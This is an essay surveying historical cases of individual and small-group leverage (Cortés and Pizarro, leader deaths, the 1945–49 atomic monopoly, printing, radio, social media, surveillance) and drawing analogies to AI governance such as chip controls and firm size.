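The Spaniards fought the Maya with weapons and experience similar to those they brought against the Aztecs and Incas, but the Maya had no single emperor to capture and no imperial capital whose fall would settle the war. Their last independent kingdom held out until 1697. This suggests that Cortés and Pizarro succeeded so quickly partly because their opponents were centralised. They could give orders through a captured ruler and recruit the subjects who hated him. If the Spaniards had lacked these advantages, the Aztec and Inca empires might have survived much longer. The conquistadors' individual leverage was real, but it depended heavily on how their opponents were organised.

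### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he picked convenient cases. He predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that he would find a similar conqueror in the same period, looked for one, and found Albuquerque within about twenty minutes. But he was looking for a successful conqueror, so his search doesn't show how often such expeditions failed. A better test would list every expedition of the period and count how many achieved their aims.

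When a listener asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or similar causes. If two expeditions succeeded and six to twelve failed, the success rate was between one in seven and one in four. Pánfilo de Narváez led one of the failed expeditions, some years after the governor of Cuba sent him to arrest Cortés. He landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, of whom four eventually reached Mexico.

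These odds are hard to interpret because most of the failed parties never found an empire to attack, and the Spaniards overthrew both of the great empires they found. The two successes were also not independent, since Pizarro copied Cortés. Even so, a low success rate would not refute Kokotajlo, who claims only that such conquests are occasionally possible. If many small groups try, one may succeed.

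### Measuring what one person changes

We can't infer from three conquests how much individuals usually matter. Tolstoy thought leaders had little influence on history, while Thomas Carlyle thought they were the key to it. In a talk reported by the Kellogg School of Management (2008), the economist Benjamin Jones contrasted these views and presented two studies that he and Benjamin Olken had designed to measure leaders' influence.

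Comparing economic growth under different leaders is not enough to show whether leaders affect growth, because growth also affects who stays in power. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* cites research showing that coups are less likely when the economy is growing well and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election in a recession. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) looked at leaders since the Second World War who died in office from natural causes or accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy.

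Jones and Olken had usable growth data for 57 of these deaths. They tested whether growth changed more than usual after a leader's death, in either direction, because the death of a good leader should slow growth and the death of a bad one should speed it up, and the two effects could cancel out in an average. They found that growth did change more than usual, and that the effect was strongest in autocracies, where fewer rules and institutions constrain the leader.

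In their estimate, leaders' contributions to annual growth have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. A leader one standard deviation better than average would leave the economy about 16 per cent larger after ten years than an average leader would. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate the contribution of every national leader since 1950 and found few whose effect was statistically significant. The two results are compatible, because leaders can matter in general even when growth figures are too noisy to identify the good ones.

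Jones and Olken's second study, *Hit or Miss?* (2009), covers assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. Countries where people try to kill the ruler differ from other countries, so Jones and Olken compared successful attempts with failed ones. Chance often decides whether an attempt succeeds. In 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking. The working paper's data covered 298 attempts and 59 killings, according to Reason's *Kill Joy*.

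A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after the assassination of an autocrat than after a failed attempt on one, and the moves tended to last. History News Network's *Harvard economist says assassinations have little effect in democracies* reports that killing a democratic leader made little difference. If autocrats who survive an attempt respond with repression, that explains part of the 13-point gap.

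Both studies found the largest effects in autocracies, probably because an autocracy depends more on one person. When an autocrat dies, the people who kept him in power may disagree about who should replace him, and the successor may be free to change almost everything, whereas a democratic leader's successor faces the same parliament, courts and voters.

These findings are mostly about people who already ran a state, so they don't show that ordinary individuals have much leverage. The assassins are an exception, because some of them changed how a country was governed with little more than a gun. But about four out of five attempts failed, and an assassin has little say in what happens afterward.

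Capturing Atahualpa helped Pizarro so much for the same reason that an autocrat's death matters so much, which is that many people obeyed one man. Atahualpa's subjects kept obeying him after he became a prisoner. Cortés found a different weakness in the Aztec empire, whose subjects and neighbours were ready to fight it. Individuals have the most influence when they control an organisation's leadership or can exploit its divisions.

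## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years after the Second World War, only the United States had atomic bombs. It also had the world's largest economy. No state in modern times has come closer to a decisive strategic advantage. The United States started from a far stronger position than Cortés and Pizarro did, yet it never tried to rule the world.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in these years, or could have gained one, and could in theory have used it to create a singleton. It could have built a large arsenal and threatened to destroy any other country's nuclear programme. It could also have given up its monopoly to create a world authority with sole control of the bomb. Americans argued for both at the time, and the second became official policy in 1946.

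### A large project and a small stockpile

When the war began, physicists in many countries knew that an atomic bomb was possible in theory. Britain started the first serious programme and later moved its experts into the American one, the Manhattan Project. The American project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Most of the money went into factories. Workers at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated the rare form of uranium that fuelled the Hiroshima bomb, and reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb.

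These factories produced few bombs at first. The US Department of Energy (1993) eventually published the official count:

| Year | American bombs | Total explosive power (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |

Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher figures, including 235 bombs for 1949. By both counts, the United States had at most a few dozen bombs until 1948.

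Hardly anyone knew how few atomic bombs the United States had. About a month after Hiroshima, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the air force asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466, when the country had enough material for one or two. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a war plan of January 1946 that assumed 196 bombs, when about seven existed. President Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the real number in 1947. In a 1949 speech reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, and complained that only a few officials knew. Military planners who did not know the size of the stockpile could not work out what the monopoly allowed them to do.

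In May 1949, a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that it could kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself make the Soviet government surrender. The Soviet Union had recently lost more than 20 million people in the war against Germany and had kept fighting. The American stockpile could therefore have killed millions of people in the Soviet Union without giving the United States control of it.

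### How the Soviet Union caught up

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American planners. One of their war plans had assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked precision industry and good uranium ore. He likened its industry to an oxcart and America's to an automobile. Many officials were so confident the monopoly would last that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests.

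Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had made a much better forecast. In September 1944 they advised that other countries could catch up within four years. They also warned that the United States could not monopolise the raw materials.

Spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to the Manhattan Project with the British team, passed technical information to the Soviet Union, and Stalin decided to copy the American method. The American government also gave some help by accident when it published an official account of the project, the Smyth Report, in August 1945. The Soviet secret police translated it and printed 30,000 copies. Groves removed a passage about an unexpected fault in the Hanford reactors from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed the deletion.

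The public believed in a single "atomic secret" that spies could steal. Scientists tried to correct this belief by pointing out that the basic physics was already public and that a bomb depended on industry, skilled people and money. One historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite estimates that the Soviet programme cost more than the American one. Stolen designs could save time and prevent mistakes, but the Soviet Union still had to find the uranium and build the factories.

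After Hiroshima, every government also knew that a bomb would work. Before then, a government might have spent a fortune on something impossible. Afterwards the Soviet Union accelerated its programme and Britain restarted its own. We can't separate the effect of this knowledge from that of the spying, because the Soviet programme had both. But Britain, France and China all went on to build bombs, so the monopoly would probably have ended even with perfect secrecy, perhaps a few years later than it did.

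Individuals had very uneven influence in this period. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and negotiate joint control. Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but the president had mainly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk. Fuchs could give the Soviet Union what he knew without anyone's agreement. He probably changed the timing of the Soviet bomb more than Bohr changed American policy, although his information was useful only to a state that could afford the factories needed to build a bomb.

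### The plan to give up the monopoly

In January 1946 the State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study international control of atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants, including David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. They wrote what is known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

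Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, unanimously rejected the obvious plan, a treaty banning atomic bombs, with inspectors to check compliance. Making fuel for power stations and making explosives for bombs require mostly the same steps, so a country could do most of the work legally and then break the treaty. One uranium separation plant alone would need about 300 inspectors who knew as much about it as the people running it, and few able scientists would want the job. Each country would also have a reason to cheat first, because it would fear that the others were cheating.

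The consultants proposed taking all the dangerous work away from national governments. A United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium mines and run the refineries and the plants that could make bomb material. It would also do its own research, so that its staff would understand any new method of evasion. Countries could still run power stations on fuel from the Authority. Inspection would be easier because a secret uranium mine would be a violation without anyone having to prove what its owner intended.

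The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that, if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would gain too great an advantage. The plan also relied on "denatured" fuel, which was supposed to be unsuitable for bombs. Other scientists criticised the idea almost immediately, and denaturing turned out not to work.

Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch made it tougher. He opened his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 with "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). He demanded swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, which no country could block with its Security Council veto. Private companies would keep much of the mining and refining. The Soviet Union would have to allow a survey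 of its resources at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

Baruch's version would have moved the world some way towards a singleton. The Authority would still have lacked general powers, such as the power to tax, but no government could have blocked punishment for atomic violations, where it mattered most. In the early years, though, only the United States could have carried out an atomic punishment. A Soviet physicist who advised his country's delegation expected any such authority to be American in reality.

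The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The United States would have had to disarm almost immediately and trust the Soviet Union not to build bombs in secret. In December 1946 the Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without them.

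### Why the talks failed

Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared the negotiations to a card game. The Soviet Union's two cards were the size of its uranium supply and the progress of its research, both unknown to the Americans. Baruch was asking the Soviets to show both before the United States decided whether to continue playing. Soviet leaders also feared that inspectors would find their factories and help the Americans bomb them, and an inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed the Soviet Union to that risk.

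Negotiating also carried risk for the Americans. Acheson's committee estimated that even the information needed for the first discussions might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year.

Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which mattered less than he thought. Wallace and others pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, other countries could go to war with or without a Security Council vote.

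Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would not have saved the talks because there were too many other obstacles. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and many American officials wanted to keep theirs. Agreement would have required something drastic, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status. They seem right about Stalin, but historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

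Zaidi and Dafoe also draw a more hopeful lesson from how quickly American policy changed. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States officially offered to give up its most powerful weapon, an idea that would have sounded naive in 1944. But support for the offer was shallow. Baruch and his team wanted a deal only if it required no substantial sacrifice from the United States, and they abandoned the idea when they could not get one. Other American officials supported international control when they thought the bomb was not helping them in negotiations, then lost interest.

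### The case for preventive war

Some people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb the Soviet Union's atomic facilities unless the Soviets accepted the Baruch Plan. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had been a pacifist, also wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace.

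One listener recalled Russell arguing in a speech that the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb, and that history suggested two such rivals would eventually fight. A war between two nuclear powers would be far worse than either world war, the argument went, so the United States should attack while it alone had the bomb. This reasoning depends on a later war being almost certain. The two countries never fought that war, but they came close enough in 1962 that its absence doesn't prove Russell's fear was foolish.

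The simplest reason for the United States not to attack the Soviet Union was a shortage of bombs, which a larger lead would have fixed. But the United States also did not know where to aim, because Soviet atomic facilities were far apart and American intelligence about them was poor. A thousand bombs would not have solved that problem unless the United States was willing to destroy most of the Soviet Union.

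The Soviet army was a further obstacle. After demobilisation it still had 175 divisions, while Western countries had roughly 775,000 soldiers on the European mainland. Zaidi and Dafoe expect that the Soviet Union would have responded to an attack by occupying Europe for at least a year. Stalin could therefore threaten America's allies without a bomb. An atomic lead alone would have reduced this danger only if American bombers could have stopped the army before it advanced.

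Americans were also tired of war and wanted their soldiers home. This might have mattered less if the government could have promised a quick victory with few American deaths. But opinion also depended on fear, and support for preventive war grew noticeably only after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb. While the monopoly lasted, many officials thought they had plenty of time, and a larger lead might have made them even more relaxed.

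Of the reasons the United States did not attack, moral objection is the hardest to assess. Some policymakers thought that starting a war would violate American principles. They had recently accepted the destruction of Japanese cities, so they objected mainly to striking first, rather than to killing civilians. A larger lead would not have removed that objection. But other obstacles to an attack were always present, so we do not know whether the moral objection would have been enough by itself.

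The years after 1949 provide a partial test. CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* estimates that the United States had 1,436 warheads to the Soviet Union's 120 in 1953, and 20,434 to 1,605 by 1960. The United States now had plenty of bombs and still did not attack. But the Soviet Union could retaliate with atomic weapons, at first mainly against Europe, so these years don't show what the United States would have done with thousands of bombs and no nuclear rival.

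Even a successful attack would only have delayed the Soviet programme, because the Soviet Union could have rebuilt its factories. To keep its monopoly, the United States would have had to prevent that rebuilding and stop every other country from starting a programme, including Britain, its closest ally. That would have required inspectors or soldiers in every industrial country for decades.

### Nine states in eighty years

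Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea followed, and nine states now have nuclear weapons. South Africa built a few and dismantled them. Many richer countries, including Germany and Japan, could have built bombs but chose not to, often because they had American protection.

The UN Atomic Energy Commission dissolved in 1952. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) contrasts the Commission's ambitions with those of the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, and suggests that limited, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly. The Agency relies heavily on the kind of inspection that the consultants of 1946 considered inadequate. It did not stop North Korea from getting the bomb, but the bomb has spread slowly, which suggests that the consultants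 were too pessimistic about what inspection can achieve alongside alliances and export controls.

The general principles of nuclear weapons have been public since 1945, but no individual or private group has built one, mostly because the explosive material is hard to produce. Barnard and colleagues explained that uranium is the only substance found in nature in useful quantities that can sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium will not explode, so a bomb-maker needs either a plant to separate out the rare form that will, or a reactor and a chemical works to make plutonium. These facilities are expensive, hard to hide and useless without many trained people. Barnard and colleagues noted that control would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

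The bomb partly supports Orwell's expectation that expensive weapons favour large states. Individuals could not acquire it, but North Korea, a small and poor state, has used it to deter much stronger ones. Even a few bombs make an invasion very dangerous, so nuclear weapons helped to preserve several independent powers without giving their citizens more leverage.

### Chips as the new uranium

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several propose controlling advanced computer chips as governments control fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Developers need large numbers of these chips to train and run the strongest models, and few companies can make them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that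 a large share of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan. A government that controlled the supply could therefore limit who builds the strongest models, much as control of uranium limits who can build a bomb.

Uranium has few uses outside power stations and weapons, so governments could restrict it without disturbing the rest of the economy. Businesses use advanced chips for many ordinary purposes. Private companies also lead AI development, whereas governments owned and paid for the early nuclear programmes. Restricting chips would therefore cost businesses much more, and more people would lobby against it.

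Physics sets a minimum quantity of uranium or plutonium for a bomb, but the number of chips needed for a given level of AI performance keeps falling as programmers find more efficient methods. A limit on chips that keeps a dangerous model out of reach this year may not do so in five years.

Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons bring little benefit once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful, so a leading country may have more reason to keep developing it. Stalin had no nuclear weapons in 1946, but the United States and China both have them now, so neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues think governments might still take that risk if they saw a rival about to gain a decisive advantage.

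Theft would matter more with AI than it did with the bomb. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, but the Soviets still needed years to make the plutonium. Someone who steals the trained parameters of an AI model has the finished product and can copy it at almost no cost. The thief still needs chips to run it, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

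## The printing press, radio and the internet

Unlike atomic bombs, pamphlets, radio sets and mobile phones became cheap enough for ordinary people, so they are a better test of the hope that cheap technology gives individuals more power. The legal scholar Tim Wu gave a reason to doubt that hope in *The Master Switch* (2010), which describes how information technologies repeatedly start out open to amateurs and end up controlled by one company or a few. States can take control in the same way. If this pattern is general, the early years of a technology are a poor guide to who will benefit from it later.

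### Printing and the Reformation

Johann Gutenberg built his press in Mainz around 1450. By 1500, 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities had at least one press, and the price of books fell by about 85 per cent as printing spread and paper and ink became cheaper. The Catholic Church was one of the printers' biggest early customers, ordering prayer books, indulgences and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks.

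In 1517 Martin Luther, a friar who taught at the University of Wittenberg, began to attack the Church's doctrines and the sale of indulgences. Over the next three years he wrote 30 publications that sold more than 300,000 copies. Jan Hus and other reformers had made similar complaints before printing existed, and the Church had crushed their movements or confined them to small sects.

*Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) uses data on 756 European cities to test whether the press helped spread Protestantism. In the raw figures, 30 per cent of cities with a press by 1500 were Protestant in 1600, compared with 35 per cent of cities without one. But printers preferred large cities and bishops' seats, where the Church was strong, so this comparison could hide a positive effect of the press.

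Rubin addressed this problem by using each city's distance from Mainz. The first printers were Gutenberg's apprentices and partners, and they kept the metal alloy for their type secret, so presses spread outward from Mainz. If distance from Mainz affected a city's religion only through printing, Rubin could use it to isolate the effect of the press. The table gives his estimates, in percentage points, of how much having a press by 1500 raised a city's chance of being Protestant.

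| Year | Comparing similar cities | Using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | 0.1 | 52.1 |
| 1560 | 9.4 | 43.6 |
| 1600 | 11.0 | 28.7 |

These estimates use between 200 and 361 cities, because many countries had no religious variation to explain. Rubin thinks the first column is too low because places under strong Church influence bought presses early but were slow to leave the Church. He also checked that distance from Mainz did not predict which cities had bishops, governed themselves or grew fastest. Even so, a rise from nothing to 52 points is very large for a result that depends on one assumption about Mainz. The evidence that printing helped the Reformation is stronger than the evidence for the size of its effect. In the published version, Rubin (2014) emphasised the smallest of his three main estimates, a difference of at least 29 points by 1600.

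The press suited a movement of outsiders. A typical pamphlet had about eight pages, was easy to hide, and could be read aloud to people who could not read. Transport was expensive and there was no copyright, so printers in one city copied what had sold in another.

### One friar's letters

Luther also influenced people directly. *Multiplex Network Ties and the Spatial Diffusion of Radical Innovations* (Becker, Rubin and colleagues, 2020) recorded where Luther sent letters, which towns he visited and where his students came from, up to the end of 1522, before any city had formally become Protestant. The study covered 300 cities in the Holy Roman Empire. By 1530, 36 per cent of the cities with any tie to Luther were Protestant, compared with 6 per cent of the rest. After accounting for presses, population, universities, bishops and distance from Wittenberg, the study found that cities with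 a tie were still 12.4 percentage points more likely to become Protestant.

Konstanz and Überlingen, two towns of similar size on opposite shores of Lake Constance, illustrate the difference. Neither had a press in 1500. Konstanz had exchanged letters with Luther and sent five students to Wittenberg. One of them came home in 1523 and won a seat on the town council in 1525. The town became Protestant in 1527 and drove out its bishop. Überlingen had no ties to Luther, burned his books and stayed Catholic.

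Luther may have had more contact with towns that already leaned his way, in which case the 12.4 points overstate his influence. Becker and colleagues therefore also simulated the spread of the Reformation among 328 cities, assuming that a city would convert once two of its trading partners had. The simulated movement started in Wittenberg and six nearby cities and spread no further, because Wittenberg was poorly connected. When Luther also converted 32 per cent of the cities he had ties with, the total rose to about 68, the number that converted in reality. This match means little, since a different percentage would have given a different total. The failure to spread by trade alone is more informative, and that result barely changed when the researchers let a city sometimes follow a single neighbour.

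Print gave Luther extraordinary leverage, but he also had powerful help. About 44 per cent of his letters went to George Spalatin, an adviser to the prince who protected him. In Antwerp, Amsterdam and other cities of the Low Countries, the Habsburg authorities empowered magistrates to censor Lutheran texts and arrest preachers, some of whom they executed. None of these cities adopted the early Reformation, although they also had ties to Luther.

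Princes elsewhere took a leading role in the movement from 1530, and a peace agreement of 1555 let most German rulers choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their subjects. Konstanz lost its independence after a military defeat, and the Habsburgs restored Catholicism there by force. Catholics had also learned to use the press. Among German-speaking cities, 43 per cent of those that printed religious pamphlets between 1517 and 1530 were Protestant, compared with 30 per cent of the others, though a gap of that size could be due to chance. Rubin's figures show no gap for pamphlets printed between 1560 and 1600.

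The Reformation permanently ended the Catholic Church's religious monopoly in western Europe, but most believers then had to follow the religion of their prince or city council instead of the pope's. Printing increased the number of religious powers and gave Martin Luther, a friar, great influence for about a decade, but it did not give ordinary people a lasting choice of religion.

### Radio under two governments

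A radio set let people listen but not broadcast, and a government could easily control the few transmitters. In Germany, outsiders were never able to use them freely. The state postal company and private investors founded nine regional stations in 1923 and 1924, which at first broadcast mainly music, literature and lectures. In 1929, when nationalists campaigned for a referendum against the Treaty of Versailles, the government of the Weimar Republic added political news that favoured its side. It gave airtime to other parties but refused it to the Nazis and the Communists. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and immediately reversed this policy.

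Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used these changes to measure how radio affected the Nazi vote. They calculated signal strength in each locality from the transmitters' position and power and the terrain, then compared how the vote changed in places with good and bad reception over five elections between 1928 and 1933. Places with good reception may have differed from others in many ways, but a permanent difference cannot easily explain why radio's effect reversed when the government changed.

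In September 1930, when German radio carried pro-government news, the Nazis won 18.2 per cent of the vote. Adena and colleagues estimate that they would have won 22.3 per cent without radio. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasting, they won 43.9 per cent, compared with an estimated 41.0 per cent without radio. The 2.9-point difference is about a quarter of the party's gain since the previous November. Violence against Social Democrats and the arrest of Communist leaders also helped the Nazis in the 1933 campaign.

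Keeping extremists off the air weakened the Nazis but did not stop them. They won 37.3 per cent of the vote in July 1932 without access to radio. The policy also did harm, because the Weimar government had made radio a political tool under state control, and Hitler gained control of it just by taking office.

Control of radio did not give the Nazis full control of opinion. Adena and colleagues looked at how many Jews the authorities deported before 1942, mostly after denunciations by other Germans, and at anti-Semitic letters to a Nazi newspaper. Radio propaganda increased both in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, such as towns where people had attacked Jews during the Black Death, but reduced both where anti-Semitism had historically been weak.

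The Rwandan station RTLM, which The Journalist's Resource describes as a key outlet for the Hutu-led government, called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority before and during the genocide of 1994. Rwanda's hills blocked the signal in some villages but not in others nearby. Yanagizawa (2009) used this to compare otherwise similar villages in a draft of *Propaganda and Conflict*, measuring participation in the violence by the number of people later prosecuted. In the final version, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly a tenth of the total, to the broadcasts. Militia violence also rose in villages near those with reception, and he estimated that this indirect effect was larger than the direct one.

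Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* cites the political scientist Scott Straus, who objected that the broadcasts mattered only because of the violence already under way. A comparison between villages cannot rule this out, because the militias and the war were present throughout the country. A few broadcasters helped to cause thousands of killings, but we do not know what they could have done without a government and militias on their side.

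### Phones, social networks and protest

Mobile phones let ordinary people send messages as well as receive them. In *Liberation Technology* (2020), Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei compared phone coverage with records of protests across Africa from 1998 to 2012. Phone companies tend to build first in busy areas, where people may protest more anyway. To isolate the effect of phones, the economists used differences in how often lightning strikes, since lightning damages equipment and slows the spread of coverage. They found that phones increased protest during economic downturns, when people had more to complain about and less to lose. Phones helped people learn how bad things were and whether their neighbours would join in.

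Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied VK, Russia's largest social network, in *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020). Its founder, Pavel Durov, had been a student in St Petersburg, and many of the first users were fellow students who invited friends from their home towns. Some towns therefore got VK early because they happened to have sent students to the university while Durov was there. The researchers compared these towns with others whose students had attended a few years earlier or later. Using data on 625 cities, they studied the protests that followed Russia's disputed parliamentary election of December 2011 and found that a 10 per cent increase in VK users raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 per cent and the number of protesters by 19 per cent.

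Support for the government was higher where more people used VK, which suggests that the network increased protest mainly by helping existing opponents coordinate, not by turning people against the government. Cities whose users were divided between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, presumably because a single network made it easier for people to find one another. But a single network also meant the state had only one company to deal with. Durov left VK in 2014, saying he had refused to give the security service data on the organisers of protests in Ukraine, and a large Russian internet company took full ownership the same year.

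Both studies measured how many people protested, not whether they won. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), the political scientist Erica Chenoweth reported that about 65 per cent of mainly nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34 per cent did after 2010. Average peak participation also fell, from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent after 2010.

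Zeynep Tufekci's *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) offers an explanation. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington had to arrange buses, food and loudspeakers for about a quarter of a million people. They could do it because they had spent years building organisations, which also taught them how to make decisions together. The crowd that occupied Istanbul's Gezi Park in 2013 formed within days through social media, with nobody to negotiate for it and no agreed way to change tactics. Governments learned that a large crowd no longer implied a strong organisation, so they had less reason to make concessions.

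The lower success rate could also have a less discouraging cause. Suppose that six out of ten strong movements win. If phones allow ten weaker movements to start, and one of those wins, the success rate falls from 60 to 35 per cent even though the number of victories has risen. More campaigns began in the 2010s than in any earlier decade, so this probably explains part of the decline. Governments also became better at repression over the same period, and we cannot tell from Chenoweth's figures how much each cause contributed.

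### Facial recognition in China

Surveillance used to take a great deal of labour. In the late 1980s East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and well over 100,000 informers in a country of 16 million people. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) argue in *From Democracies to Autocracies* that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour needed to sustain authoritarian practices, though it did not create them.

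The best measurements come from an earlier generation of AI. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman examined almost three million Chinese government contracts from the 2010s and records of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest. After unrest, local authorities bought more cameras and facial recognition software. To test whether these purchases reduced unrest, the researchers used the weather, since people are more likely to protest on fine days. Fine weather increased unrest less in places that had already bought more of the technology.

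The companies that won these contracts then developed more software, for private customers as well as the police, and became more likely to export. Spending on repression therefore funded innovation, which made further repression easier. This result goes against the common belief that dictatorships fall behind because they stifle new ideas, but it covers only one industry, in which the state was an unusually useful customer.

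The data on unrest came from news reports, and a government that watches its citizens closely may also be better at keeping protests out of the news. Some of the measured fall in unrest could therefore be a fall in reporting. The software only identified people, and police officers still had to arrest them.

Sania and colleagues also looked for more recent evidence outside China, examining six systems that Bernard (2026) describes in detail in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*. One is Sfera, which lets passengers on the Moscow Metro pay by showing their faces. According to the researchers, the police have used it to find people who took part in earlier protests and arrest them before the next one. The other five are number-plate cameras in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain, a welfare fraud detector in Amsterdam, an Israeli military system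 for identifying militants and a policing database in Xinjiang.

Four of the six systems began with private companies or public-private partnerships, and four were introduced after a security crisis. Democracies used some of the same features as autocracies, such as combining many databases and relying heavily on automated decisions. But the researchers chose only systems in areas that already worried them and for which they could find enough information. The six cases can therefore show how AI helps a government control people, but not how often it does so or how much difference it makes.

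### How long an early advantage lasts

Wu's cycle fits some of these technologies much better than others. Amateurs filled the American airwaves until a 1912 law required them to have licences and restricted them to wavelengths that nobody else wanted, and by the 1930s commercial networks dominated. German radio had no such open period, and neither did facial recognition in China, where the government was a major early customer. The state had an advantage from the start in both cases because the expensive part, a transmitter or a citywide system of cameras and databases, was useful mainly to a large organisation.

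Social media was open for a time, and the companies that ran it grew very large. Russian protesters used VK for free in 2011, but the company owned the servers and user records. Printing was harder to control because a small workshop owned everything it needed, and a ban in one city sent business to printers in the next. Germany's political divisions protected these printers. A single government of all Germany, with the powers the Habsburgs had in the Low Countries, could probably have stopped Luther early on.

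The length of the open period also varied. German princes needed more than a decade to take charge of the Reformation, whereas Hitler's government needed five weeks to turn radio to its advantage. A short period can still matter if people use it to build organisations that last. Luther's students became preachers and town councillors, and in many cities the churches they founded survived after the princes took over. The Gezi Park protesters had much faster communications than Luther, but the police cleared the park in about two weeks and no comparable organisation remained.

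## Computers, company size and organisations staffed by AI

By the 1980s, small companies could afford computers. In 1987 the management researcher Thomas Malone and his co-authors predicted that this would move business from large hierarchies to markets, because computers would make it easier to find and deal with outside suppliers. Early evidence supported this prediction. *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (1994), by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors, compared American industries and found that investment in information technology was followed by a fall in the average size of firms. The fall was largest after two to three years.

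Later data show the opposite. *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang, 2023) used confidential US census records on about 5,000 firms from 2004 to 2013. When a firm spent 1 per cent more on IT per worker, it had about 0.06 per cent more employees the next year and about 0.1 per cent more sales. If these ratios hold for bigger changes, a firm that doubled its IT spending per worker would have about 4 per cent more staff and 7 per cent more sales.

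Large firms can afford more IT, so firm size may drive IT spending rather than the reverse. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors therefore looked at how many people in each industry work sitting down, because industries full of desk workers had more use for computers, whatever the size of their firms. The estimates again linked IT to larger firms, most clearly when size was measured by sales. IT probably caused the growth, but industries with many desk workers, such as finance, also changed in other ways after 2000, so this isn't certain.

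### How both findings can be true

The average size of firms can fall while the largest firm's share of employment grows. Suppose an industry has one firm with 1,000 workers and nine with 100 each. The average firm has 190 workers, and the largest employs 53 per cent of the industry's workers. If the largest firm grows to 1,200 workers and twenty firms of 30 replace the other nine, the average falls to 86, but the largest firm's share rises to 67 per cent.

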